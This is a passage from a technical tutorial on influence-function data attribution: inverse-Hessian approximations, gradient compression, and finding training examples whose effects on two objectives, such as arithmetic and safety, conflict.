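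where the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of all the training examples. The matrix in the middle stands in for the inverse Hessian. Park and colleagues average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the effect of random choices in training.

Finally, they move every score towards zero by a fixed threshold, and scores smaller than the threshold become exactly zero. This suits their aim of predicting retraining results, but it can hide conflicts. With a threshold of 0.3, an example at $(+0.9, -0.2)$ becomes $(+0.6, 0)$. Developers looking for conflicts should keep the scores from before this step and judge the noise in each column separately.

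### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A neural network's Hessian seldom has the properties the formula needs, so most methods replace it with $G + \lambda I$. Here $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, and the damping term $\lambda$ is a small positive number that makes the sum invertible. For a large model, even $G$ is too big to compute in full.

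LiSSA, the method that Koh and Liang used, finds the corrected gradient by repeatedly improving a guess $v$. Each step measures how far $(G+\lambda I)v$ is from the objective gradient and adjusts $v$ to shrink the difference. A step uses a small batch of training data and takes at least as much computation as an ordinary gradient. LiSSA may need thousands of steps, and developers must repeat the process for each objective.

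EK-FAC avoids the repetition by using the structure of a network's layers. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the list of the layer's inputs and the list of loss gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC assumes the two lists vary independently, so it can describe the layer's curvature with one matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each of these matrices has 4,096 rows, whereas the full curvature matrix would have about 16.8 million. Developers compute the two matrices once and use them for every objective. A simpler version, K-FAC, saves a pass over the training data by leaving out a correction to the strength of curvature in each direction. *Under the Influence* reports that this correction did not clearly improve the scores.

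Researchers disagree about which approach has the smaller error. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC is much more accurate than LiSSA for large models, but their derivation assumes that EK-FAC gets the directions of curvature right and only their strengths wrong. This leaves out error in the directions, which is likely. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that LiSSA approaches the exact answer as it runs longer, while EK-FAC's error remains no matter how much computing power is available.

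Their method, ASTRA, combines the two. If $g$ is the objective gradient and $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation to $G+\lambda I$, each step changes the current estimate by

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha P^{-1}\left[(G+\lambda I)v - g\right].$$

The bracket contains the remaining error, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Without $P^{-1}$, the error shrinks quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. Multiplying by $P^{-1}$ divides by the approximate curvature, which makes these rates more similar. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's answer, and it usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. It reuses the EK-FAC matrices, so a second objective adds only a few hundred steps.

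Wang and colleagues tested the scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), proposed by Park and colleagues. To compute it, researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, each often half the full set. They predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and the LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when its scores were averaged over several trained models. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional image network, where ASTRA's averaged scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC's reached 0.25. The tests included GPT-2, but no model as large as those developers now fine-tune.

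In a further experiment on two small image classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that dropping the flat directions and keeping only those of high curvature lowered the LDS. Stopping LiSSA early has a similar effect, because it acts like extra damping and weakens the flat directions most. Choe and colleagues had found some evidence in favor of keeping high-curvature directions, since projections onto them beat random projections on two image datasets, though not on GPT-2. The amount of damping may explain part of the difference, since strong damping suppresses flat directions anyway and Wang and colleagues used very little in this experiment.

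### Compressing and storing the gradients

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient of about 16.8 million numbers for every training example. This gradient is built by multiplying two lists for each token, the layer's inputs and the loss gradient at its outputs, and LoGRA shortens both lists before multiplying them. One random matrix reduces the 4,096 inputs to 32 numbers, and another does the same for the loss gradient at the outputs. Their product is a 32 by 32 matrix with 1,024 entries, which LoGRA sums over the example's tokens. This avoids forming the full gradient, and random projection approximately preserves dot products. Projecting the two lists separately also keeps the random matrices small. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions, Choe and colleagues give the size of these matrices as about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a single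 matrix that projects the whole gradient.

LoRIF compresses the result again. It approximates the 32 by 32 matrix with a rank-1 factorization, $uv^{\top}$, the product of one column and one row. The column and the row have 32 numbers each, so LoRIF stores 64 numbers where LoGRA stores 1,024. At four bytes per number, the whole Tulu 3 collection would need about 3.8 GB for this one layer with LoGRA and 0.24 GB with LoRIF. The plain dot product of two compressed gradients, $uv^{\top}$ and $u'v'^{\top}$, is $(u^{\top}u')(v^{\top}v')$, so the computer does not have to rebuild either matrix.

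The saving allows for a larger projection. In tests on OLMo-3-7B, *LoRIF* measured how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the model's answer. The rise was 0.55% with LoGRA, which stored 1,639 GiB of gradients, and 0.99% with LoRIF, which used a larger projection but stored only 647 GiB. The paper also compared estimators on GPT2-small, with these results for 487 queries:

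| Method | LDS | Stored data | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, high storage | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium storage | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

TrackStar is another method that combines projected gradients with a curvature correction. The plain product scored very low even though it succeeded on mislabelled images, so an estimator that can find bad labels may still predict retraining poorly. EK-FAC was the most accurate but had to recompute the training gradients repeatedly for the 487 queries. With two objectives it needs less computation than that comparison suggests, because a single pass can handle both.

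*dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes another software library, tested EK-FAC on OLMo-3-7B. Scores from full EK-FAC had a correlation of 0.40 with reference effects. A version with projected gradients had a correlation of 0.30, but it ran 27 times as fast and needed 40 GB of memory instead of 139 GB. In a less demanding test, the projected version was slightly more accurate than the full version.

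Reddy and colleagues reduced computation and storage further when they scored Tulu 3 for safety. They used rank-1 storage, dropped the curvature correction and computed gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They dropped the correction because they only needed to rank examples for removal. But the correction can change a ranking too, and a search for conflicts depends on the sign of each score. Compression makes sign errors more likely for weak scores, which are often sums of positive and negative parts that nearly cancel.

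### Product or cosine

The sizes of both gradients enter the dot product as factors:

$$\nabla V^{\top}\nabla L(z) = \lVert\nabla V\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert\cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. The training gradient's size, $\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert$, appears in both of an example's scores, so an example with a large gradient can have extreme values in both columns even if it is only weakly aligned with either objective. Gradient cosine divides by both sizes and leaves $\cos\alpha$.

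Suppose both objective gradients have size 1. Example A has a gradient of size 10 and cosines of $+0.1$ with arithmetic and $-0.1$ with safety. Example B has a gradient of size 1 and cosines of $+0.8$ and $-0.8$. The products are $(+1, -1)$ for A and $(+0.8, -0.8)$ for B, so A ranks as the stronger conflict by product and B by cosine. The product is better for predicting which example will change the model more, while the cosine is better for finding an example whose content bears specifically on the two objectives.

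Large gradients often belong to unusual or badly fitted examples. Choe and colleagues found that uncorrected lists frequently had such outliers at the top, so they divided each score by a measure of the example's influence on itself. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified examples from some of their lists because these examples strongly affected many unrelated test items. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses the cosine to find training examples that lead a model to give harmful replies.

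Direct comparisons of the cosine and the product are scarce. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports two training runs in which one model wrote practice problems for another and was rewarded based on gradient alignment. Over the last quarter of training, accuracy was 58.3% with the cosine and 56.0% with the product, but the product had done better earlier on unfamiliar problems. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of runs in a different application.

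The cosine cannot compare total effects. An example with a cosine of 0.9 and a tiny gradient would barely change the model, and adding up the cosines of 1,000 examples does not predict what removing them would do. When developers train with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, the product is only an approximate measure of total effects. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) lists gradients adjusted for Adam as a separate option.

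If each objective has a single averaged gradient, the choice between dot product and cosine does not affect which examples have opposite signs, because dividing by a positive size leaves the sign unchanged. It can still change which conflicts rank highest and which exceed a noise threshold. Signs can change if developers compute a cosine for each validation item and then average, since this gives items with small gradients more weight. The simplest solution is to store the dot products and add a column for each training gradient's size. Developers can then calculate either version, and they will need the sizes later to check whether gradient size alone explains a result.

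### Helpful and harmful examples may need different estimators

Finding conflicting examples requires an estimator that is reliable at both ends of the ranking. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, found signs that the plain gradient product is not. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on TL;DR, a dataset in which people chose the better of two summaries. To save computation, they kept about 8,500 pairs, discarded the original posts and trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters totaling about 0.12% of the model.

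They scored every training pair against 100 validation pairs in two ways. The first score was the plain gradient product, which they call gradient similarity. For the second, they corrected each validation gradient with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to apply the inverse Hessian. They then removed examples from one end of each ranking, retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy on 1,000 new pairs.

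Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful examples. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by the corrected scores reduced it only to about 56%. The corrected scores were better at finding harmful examples. Removing the 10% they ranked most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the data, while removing examples by gradient similarity did about as well as removing them at random.

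The second finding is much less secure, because the 1.5% gain was not statistically significant and the study used one small dataset. The two methods also largely agreed on which examples were worst, so it is harder to explain why one would be better at finding harmful examples. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that curvature matters more for harmful examples because the loss is more sharply curved around them, but they did not test this.

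If the asymmetry is real, a table of plain products will show which objective an example helps more reliably than which one it harms. It will miss some real conflicts and show some false ones. Using a different estimator for each column would bring back specification mismatch. A safer approach is to compute the table twice, once with each estimator, and prioritize examples whose two scores each keep the same sign in both tables.

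## Sorting examples into those that help both, harm both or conflict

In the finished table, each training example has an influence vector $(I_A, I_B)$, its scores on objectives A and B. If we plot the score on A horizontally and the score on B vertically, the axes divide the plane into four regions. Examples at the upper right help both objectives, and examples at the lower left harm both. Those at the lower right help A but harm B, and those at the upper left help B but harm A. Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, use this plane for classifiers, with one axis per class, and call the two mixed regions "tradeoff regions".

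A model with two parameters and five training examples can illustrate the sorting. Suppose the gradient of the validation loss is $(1, 0)$ for A and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for B. Without a curvature correction, each score is the dot product of a training example's gradient with one of these validation gradients. Example $z_1$ has the gradient $(2, 0)$, so it scores $2$ on A and $-0.6 \times 2 = -1.2$ on B.

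| Example | Training gradient | Influence vector | Region | Vector with Hessian diag(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(2, -1.2)$ | Helps A, harms B | $(2, -1.2)$ |
| $z_2$ | $(-1, -1)$ | $(-1, -0.2)$ | Harms both | $(-1, 0.4)$ |
| $z_3$ | $(1, 2)$ | $(1, 1)$ | Helps both | $(1, -0.2)$ |
| $z_4$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $(-1, 1.4)$ | Harms A, helps B | $(-1, 0.8)$ |
| $z_5$ | $(-1, -2)$ | $(-1, -1)$ | Harms both | $(-1, 0.2)$ |

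Removing $z_5$ should improve both objectives, and so should giving $z_3$ more weight. Examples $z_1$ and $z_4$ each help one objective and harm the other, and the table alone is not enough to decide what to do with them.

### Conflicting examples that help together

Deleting both would be a mistake. To first order, the effects of small weight changes add up, so giving $z_1$ and $z_4$ the same extra weight has the effect

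$$(2, -1.2) + (-1, 1.4) = (1, 0.2).$$

Each example harms one objective, but together they help both, so removing the pair would harm both. They help both objectives as long as $z_4$ gets between 0.86 and 2 times the extra weight of $z_1$. Nahin and colleagues make the same argument with a pair of examples from opposite tradeoff regions to justify reweighting a dataset instead of only deleting from it.

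Adding up the influence scores of examples is reliable only for small changes. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes choosing fine-tuning data for a language model that had to do well on seven benchmarks. The highest-scoring examples had higher average influence on almost every benchmark than those chosen by the paper's own, more balanced method, but the model trained on the highest-scoring examples performed worse. The paper concludes that the benefits of high-scoring examples do not simply add up.

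The regions also depend on the estimator, because a curvature correction can reverse a score's sign. If the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the correction divides the second entry of every training gradient by 4. Example $z_3$ then moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -0.2)$, so it becomes a conflict only because the estimator changed. All five examples now conflict. Equal extra weight on $z_1$ and $z_4$ no longer helps B, but giving $z_4$ 1.75 times as much extra weight as $z_1$ has the effect $(0.25, 0.2)$. So some reweighting may still improve both objectives even when every example conflicts.

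### When no reweighting can improve both

Let $v_i$ be the influence vector of example $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be a small increase or decrease in its weight. To first order, the improvement in the two objectives is $\sum_i \delta_i v_i$.

If two of the vectors do not lie on the same line through the origin, every point in the plane is a linear combination of them. This includes $(1, 1)$, so some reweighting improves both objectives.

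If all the vectors lie on one line through the origin, in the direction $(a, b)$, every reweighting has the effect $t(a, b)$ for some number $t$. When $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, a suitable $t$ improves both objectives. When they have opposite signs, improving one objective harms the other. When one is zero, the corresponding objective does not change, but the other can improve.

To first order, therefore, reweighting cannot improve both objectives exactly when all the influence vectors lie on one line through the origin whose slope is not positive. (This includes a vertical line and the case where every vector is zero.) Nahin and colleagues state the condition as all examples lying close to the line $y = -x$, which is the special case where the two losses have equal scales. Doubling the loss for B changes the line to $y = -2x$ but does not make any new improvement possible. When Nahin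 and colleagues built an artificial two-class problem in which neither class could gain without a loss to the other, the influence vectors fell roughly on a straight line.

The condition is closely related to Pareto stationarity, a standard idea in optimization. *MultiBalance* (2024) defines a model as Pareto stationary when no small change in its parameters can lower every loss. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) describes a test that mixes the objectives' gradients, using non-negative weights that add up to 1, and finds the shortest mixture. If this mixture has length zero, the model is Pareto stationary. Otherwise, a small step in the opposite direction lowers all the losses. In the toy model, the shortest mixture is half of each gradient added together, or $(0.2, 0.4)$, so both losses can still fall. The gradient of $z_3$ is five times this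 mixture, which is why $z_3$ helps both objectives equally.

With two objectives, a model is Pareto stationary when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. If they are opposite, each example's score on B is the same negative multiple of its score on A, so all the vectors lie on a line with a negative slope. The vectors can also lie on such a line when the model is not Pareto stationary. For example, if the training set contained only copies of $z_1$, every vector would be $(2, -1.2)$. A step against $(0.2, 0.4)$ would still help both objectives, but no reweighting could, so the model would need new data.

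For three or more objectives, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the number of objectives. Reweighting cannot improve all the objectives when some set of non-negative weights, not all zero, makes the weighted sum of scores zero for every example. Nahin and colleagues checked for this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. In their tests on ten-class photographs, the first direction always accounted for more than 20% of the variance, which they took as a sign that the vectors did not fit a hyperplane. However, ten-dimensional vectors on a hyperplane can still spread out in nine directions, so the variance in the first direction does not show whether they fit one. It would be better to check the direction with the least variance, which has none if the vectors lie on a hyperplane.

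Measured scores contain noise, so they never lie exactly on a line, and there will always seem to be room for improvement. Developers need to compare the spread of the points around the best-fitting line with the noise in the scores. The first-order condition has other limits. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a Pareto stationary neural network may still be far from the best available trade-off, and that even a Pareto optimal model can perform unacceptably on a critical task.

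### Why some scores must be negative

At an unregularised optimum, meaning a minimum of the average training loss with no added penalty on the parameters, the training gradients sum to zero. The scores on any objective then do so too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(z_i, V) = \nabla V^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i) = 0.$$

The five training gradients in the example sum to $(0, 0)$, so each column of scores also sums to zero, with or without the Hessian. Even with clean data, some examples must therefore harm an objective unless all of its scores are zero.

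*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) states this property for a wide class of statistical estimates. In a simple regression with a correct model and no faulty data, they expect about half the scores to be negative. Even a very large score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is faulty or the example is a gross outlier. In a microcredit study of about 16,500 households, removing a single household changed the estimated effect on business profit from −4.55 to 0.4 dollars every two weeks. Removing 15 households raised it to a statistically significant 7.03. A negative score means only that an example pulls the model away from an objective while the rest of the data pulls it toward that objective.

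Because the scores sum to zero, developers who can only reduce weights can still achieve, to first order, the same effects as if they could also increase them. Adding the same weight to every example has no effect, so they can subtract a constant from all the planned changes until none is positive. In the toy model, adding weight to $z_1$ and $z_4$ has the same effect as reducing it on $z_2$, $z_3$ and $z_5$, even though $z_3$ helps both objectives.

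Real scores often do not sum to zero, because developers add a penalty such as weight decay or stop training early. With plain gradient products, one more small gradient step on the whole training set would then help the objective if the column's average is positive and harm it if the average is negative.

Rescaling influence scores can change their signs if it involves subtracting the average. Dai, Zhang and colleagues found that scores for some tasks were orders of magnitude larger than for others, so they subtracted each column's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Dividing changes which examples look extreme but doesn't change any signs. Subtracting can. If the mean score on safety is $0.3$, an example at $0.1$ becomes negative even though it still helps safety, just less than average. This may not matter for choosing the best examples, but developers who want to sort examples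 into regions should divide without subtracting.

### How many conflicts to expect

Two objectives will disagree about many examples even if the training data have no special structure. Suppose the training gradients are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Only the part of a gradient that lies in the plane of the two objective directions affects its scores, and this part is equally likely to point anywhere on a circle. The score on A is positive over one half of the circle. The score on B is positive over another half, which is turned by the angle $\alpha$ between the objectives. The signs differ in the two wedges that belong to only one of these halves. Each wedge has the angle $\alpha$, so

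$$\text{share with opposite signs} = \frac{2\alpha}{360^\circ} = \frac{\alpha}{180^\circ}.$$

The result is well known in computer science, where programs use the signs of random projections to find similar items quickly. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) gives a short proof, and *Sign-Full Random Projections* (2018) gives the probability that the signs agree as $1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

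In the toy model, the cosine between the objectives is $-0.6$, which is an angle of about 127 degrees, so the baseline is about 70%. For two unrelated objectives, which are at right angles, the baseline is 50%. If half of a dataset "conflicts" between arithmetic and safety, the two objectives may therefore simply be unrelated.

Gradients in real networks are far from isotropic, but a curvature correction can bring them closer. The score with an inverse Hessian equals the dot product of $H^{-1/2}\nabla V$ and $H^{-1/2}\nabla L(z)$. If this transformation whitens the training gradients, making them isotropic, the formula holds with the angle between the transformed gradients of the two objectives. With the Hessian from the example, that angle is 146 degrees and the baseline rises to 81%.

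Developers can also calculate a baseline from the table itself, without any such assumption about the gradients. If the scores in the two columns are roughly normal with means near zero and have a correlation of $r$, the expected share of examples with opposite signs is $\arccos(r)/180^\circ$. If a group of examples, such as arithmetic word problems, has a much higher share than this, that is a better reason to read the group closely than the total number of conflicts.

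### How wrong signs create false conflicts

A wrong sign in either column can make an example that helps both objectives, or harms both, look like a conflict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples truly conflict, each estimated sign is right 80% of the time, and errors in the two columns are independent.

- A true conflict shows opposite signs if both signs are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. This flags 68 of the 100 true conflicts.
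- Any other example shows opposite signs if exactly one sign is wrong, which has a probability of $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. This flags 288 of the other 900.

Only 68 of the 356 flagged examples, or 19%, are real conflicts. A few of these have both signs wrong, so they harm the objective they are flagged as helping and help the other. The share of real conflicts rises to 51% at 95% accuracy and to 85% at 99%. False conflicts are a smaller problem when real ones are common. If 70% of the examples truly conflicted, 83% of the flagged examples would be real conflicts even at 80% accuracy.

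Treating the errors in the two scores as independent is a simplification, because both scores use the same training gradient. An error in that gradient tends to shift both scores the same way when the objectives' gradients point in similar directions, which creates few false conflicts, but it shifts the scores in opposite ways when those gradients are nearly opposite. In the toy model, isotropic noise alone would place about 70% of examples with no real effect in the two conflict regions.

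There is little direct evidence on how often the signs of individual examples' scores are right. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers a rough comparison, based on 75 fitted feature weights. Between different draws of 2,000 evaluation prompts, 77% to 80% of the weights kept their sign. Between two larger sets, which shared many prompts, 96% did. Two draws can agree on the wrong sign, so these percentages don't measure accuracy directly. If every sign has the same chance of being right and errors are independent, 80% agreement corresponds to 89% accuracy.

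### Setting thresholds

A threshold leaves the weakest scores unclassified, and its size should reflect the measured noise. Sources of noise include the choice of validation items and randomness in training. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that scores are very sensitive to training randomness. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two training images of the same class. One image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

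Developers can measure both sources together.

1. Train $J$ models with different random seeds, and split each objective's validation set into $J$ separate parts. Score every training example with the first model on the first part, the second model on the second part, and so on.
2. For each example and objective, calculate the mean $\bar I$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the $J$ scores. The standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{J}$. With only a few models this estimate is unstable, so it helps to pool the variances of examples with similar gradient sizes.
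3. Call an example conflicting only if its two means have opposite signs and each is more than $c$ standard errors from zero.

Suppose two such runs give $z_4$ scores of 1.1 and 1.7 on B, and give $z_2$ scores of 0.2 and −0.6. The means are 1.4 and −0.2, as in the table, and the pooled standard error is 0.35. With $c = 2$, the threshold is 0.7. The mean for $z_4$ is well above this, but the mean for $z_2$ is smaller than the threshold in magnitude, so $z_2$ is classified as harming A with no clear effect on B, rather than as harming both.

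The right value of $c$ depends on the size of the dataset. In the worst case for the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, every example clearly helps A and none affects B. With normally distributed noise, a threshold of two standard errors would still flag about 21,000 conflicts, three would flag about 1,300, and four about 30.

Developers can use the same runs to estimate the number of false alarms. They flip the sign of B's scores in half of the runs before averaging, which for two runs gives half the difference between them. Any real effect cancels out, but the noise has the same variance as before, so the number of conflicts found with these averages is roughly the number to expect from examples with no effect on B.

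More runs also reduce the noise itself. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that averaging $E$ independent scoring runs divides the noise variance by $E$. They estimate that variance as half the variance of the difference between two runs, although single-model TRAK was so noisy that they used five. Their formulas concern predictions for whole subsets of the training data, but the same algebra applies to single examples. If both the true scores and the noise are normal, the angle formula gives the accuracy of the signs:

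$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arctan\sqrt{c_E}}{180^\circ},$$

where $c_E$ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the true scores. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a ratio of about 0.53. Averaging four runs raises the accuracy to 89%, and averaging ten raises it to 93%. In the example with 10% true conflicts, the share of flagged examples that are real would rise from 19% to 31% and then 42%. Averaging alone is thus an expensive way to remove false conflicts, and a threshold is still necessary.

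An average can also hide a conflict. If an example scores $(3, -1)$ in one run and $(-1, 3)$ in another, its mean is $(1, 1)$, although it conflicted both times. Panda and colleagues describe a related problem with two hypothetical training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and removing the second raises it by 1% in a tenth of training runs. The mean effect is the same, but the first example matters more to a developer who trains once, and the second to one who trains many times and keeps the best model. It therefore helps to record how often each example falls in the same region across runs.

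Panda and colleagues define influence as a hypothesis test that compares the results of training with and without an example. If both sets of results are normally distributed with equal spread, the influence $\mu$ is the difference between the two means, measured in standard deviations. Even at $\mu = 1$, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the removal in only 26% of single runs. Their algorithm estimates $\mu$ from one training run by comparing the gradients of batches that include the example with the gradients of batches that don't.

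None of these thresholds can detect an error that is the same in every run. If the true Hessian has entries 1 and 4, the plain gradient product will give $z_3$ a positive score on B every time developers compute it. They can find this kind of error only by comparing the scores with those from a different estimator or by retraining.

### What a difference or weighted sum loses

Subtracting the score on B from the score on A produces a single ranking, but it doesn't show which examples conflict. Like the fairness gap, the difference measures only which objective an example favors. Examples at $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ both get a difference of 2, although the first helps both objectives and the second conflicts. In the toy model, $z_3$ and $z_5$ both get zero, so the best example for the two objectives ties with one of the worst. Some safety filters rank training data by a similar difference, between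 an example's similarity to unsafe answers and its similarity to safe ones.

A weighted sum, which can hide a conflict in a single example, can also rise across the whole dataset while one of the objectives gets worse. Suppose the loss for A has four times its previous scale, so that its scores count four times as much in the total, and developers give each example extra weight in proportion to its total. The effect on B is then the sum over all examples of the total times the score on B:

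$$4\sum_i I_A(z_i)I_B(z_i) + \sum_i I_B(z_i)^2 = 4(-1.6) + 5.44 = -0.96.$$

The total improves, but B gets worse. With equal scales, the same procedure would have improved B by 3.84. *ConflictGuide* (2026) calls this kind of failure "weighted-sum masking".

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a language model receives one combined score for several goals. It proves that, for a small training step, each goal improves or declines according to the sign of the covariance between its own reward and the combined score. A goal that is easy to improve can dominate the combined score and leave a harder one with a negative covariance, so the harder goal declines. In a test on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on a fixed weighted sum made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell by 14.9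 percentage points from its peak. Eight other ways of combining the goals did not reliably solve the problem, although most of them improved all three goals in a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B.

Data selection experiments support the same conclusion, but the differences are small. When Dai, Zhang and colleagues chose 15% of a fine-tuning dataset by the sum of the influence scores, Llama-3-8B averaged 44.9 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for a random 15%. Their balanced method reached 46.1. It repeatedly adds the example whose influence on some validation item most exceeds the selected set's current average for that item. Selecting by the sum did beat random selection when they kept only 5% of the data.

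Sener and Koltun argue that minimizing a weighted sum makes sense only when the objectives do not compete. A weighted sum of influence scores is easier to defend if developers have already decided how much of one objective they would give up for the other, because the sum then reflects that decision. They still need the separate columns to see how much they are giving up.

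## Reading a conflicting example as an explanation

After applying a noise threshold, developers have a list of conflicting examples, such as arithmetic problems that help arithmetic but harm safety. The scores don't show what these examples have in common. The conflict could come from their answers, their wording or the two objectives themselves. To find out, developers have to read the examples, propose a shared feature and test the proposal.

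### From a list to a testable statement

1. Read the strongest examples in all four regions, not only the two conflict regions. A feature that is just as common among examples that harm both objectives does not explain a conflict. To rank conflicts, developers can use the weaker of an example's two scores, measured in standard errors, so that both effects are large at the top of the list.
2. Pair each flagged example with an unflagged one from the same source, with a similar length and gradient size. Without this matching, the flagged examples may differ from the rest only because they come from one dataset or have large gradients.
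3. Count how often each candidate feature occurs in the flagged and unflagged groups.
4. Define the feature precisely enough for another person to decide whether an example has it, and predict its effect on both objectives.
5. Remove every example with the feature, flagged or not, and retrain. Compare the result with removing the same number of matched examples that lack the feature.

Reddy and colleagues automated the comparison for the data they removed from Tulu 3. For each source dataset, they measured how often words and word pairs appeared in the removed and kept examples. In one mathematics dataset, error messages from failed Python code were more common among the removed examples. But the filter removed only about 13% of the examples with such messages, against 8% of the whole dataset. The last step has to include the examples with the feature that the filter did not flag, because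 they are the majority. Reddy and colleagues suggest this test for the error messages but did not run it.

Researchers can also test a feature by adding examples that have it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Reddy and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. They searched for web documents that activate a model's internal features for harmful personas, then fine-tuned on those documents to see whether they cause misalignment. They say their results suggest that a question-and-answer format or AI-written phrasing was important for the effect, which would mean that a document's theme was not enough by itself.

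A removal test that finds no effect is hard to interpret. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an attempt to stop a model from saying "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of documents that attribution methods selected did not make the phrase any rarer. Training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone, also reproduced most of a model's general assistant-like behaviours. Many different examples may therefore teach the same behaviour. If so, a test that finds no effect shows only that the removed examples were unnecessary, and they may still have contributed to the behaviour.

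### Three reasons for a conflict

An example may conflict because its label is wrong. An image of a 9 labeled "4" trains a classifier to answer "4" more often, which can lower the loss on class 4 while raising it on class 9. In preference data, the equivalent error is marking the worse answer as preferred. If wrong labels explain the conflicts, people who check labels without seeing the influence scores should reject more labels among flagged examples than among matched unflagged ones, and correcting the labels should remove the conflicts.

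The two aims may also really conflict. In a correct answer about the lethal dose of a medicine, the same sentence could help medical accuracy and harm refusal. Reviewers would accept the label, and changing the format or tone would not remove the conflict. This explanation is the hardest of the three to establish, because someone may later find a rewrite that does remove it.

In other cases, the harm comes from a side feature that the example does not need, such as its format or tone. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe how models learn such cues in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can learn to associate the behaviour with an incidental property of its chunk. For example, if the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, the model may learn to respond to formal language with code. When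 asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question apparently triggered a habit of contradiction.

| Cause of the conflict | Blind check of the label | Scores after an edit | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Reviewers reject it | Correcting the label removes the conflict | Correct the label |
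| Real trade-off | Reviewers accept it | The conflict survives changes of format and tone | Decide how much each aim matters |
| Side feature | Reviewers accept it | Rewriting removes the harm and keeps the help | Rewrite the example |

Rescoring an edited example takes little compute because it needs only one new training gradient. Suppose the cherry-tree problem scores $+3$ on arithmetic and $-3$ on safety. If the same solution written as algebra scores $+2.8$ and $-0.2$, the narrative style probably caused the harm. If it scores $+2.9$ and $-3.1$, something else caused it. But the model has already trained on the original, so its gradient may be smaller than an unfamiliar rewrite's. Developers should therefore rewrite some unflagged examples in the same way and measure how much their scores change, or compare gradient cosines.

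### Finding wrong labels

The evidence for influence scores is strongest when the cause is a wrong label. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) studied labeling errors that affect one group more than another. They took the 4s and 9s from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and relabeled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s. They trained a small neural network on these images and then used only the diagonal of the Hessian to calculate how much each training image harmed the network's predictions on the test images it got wrong.

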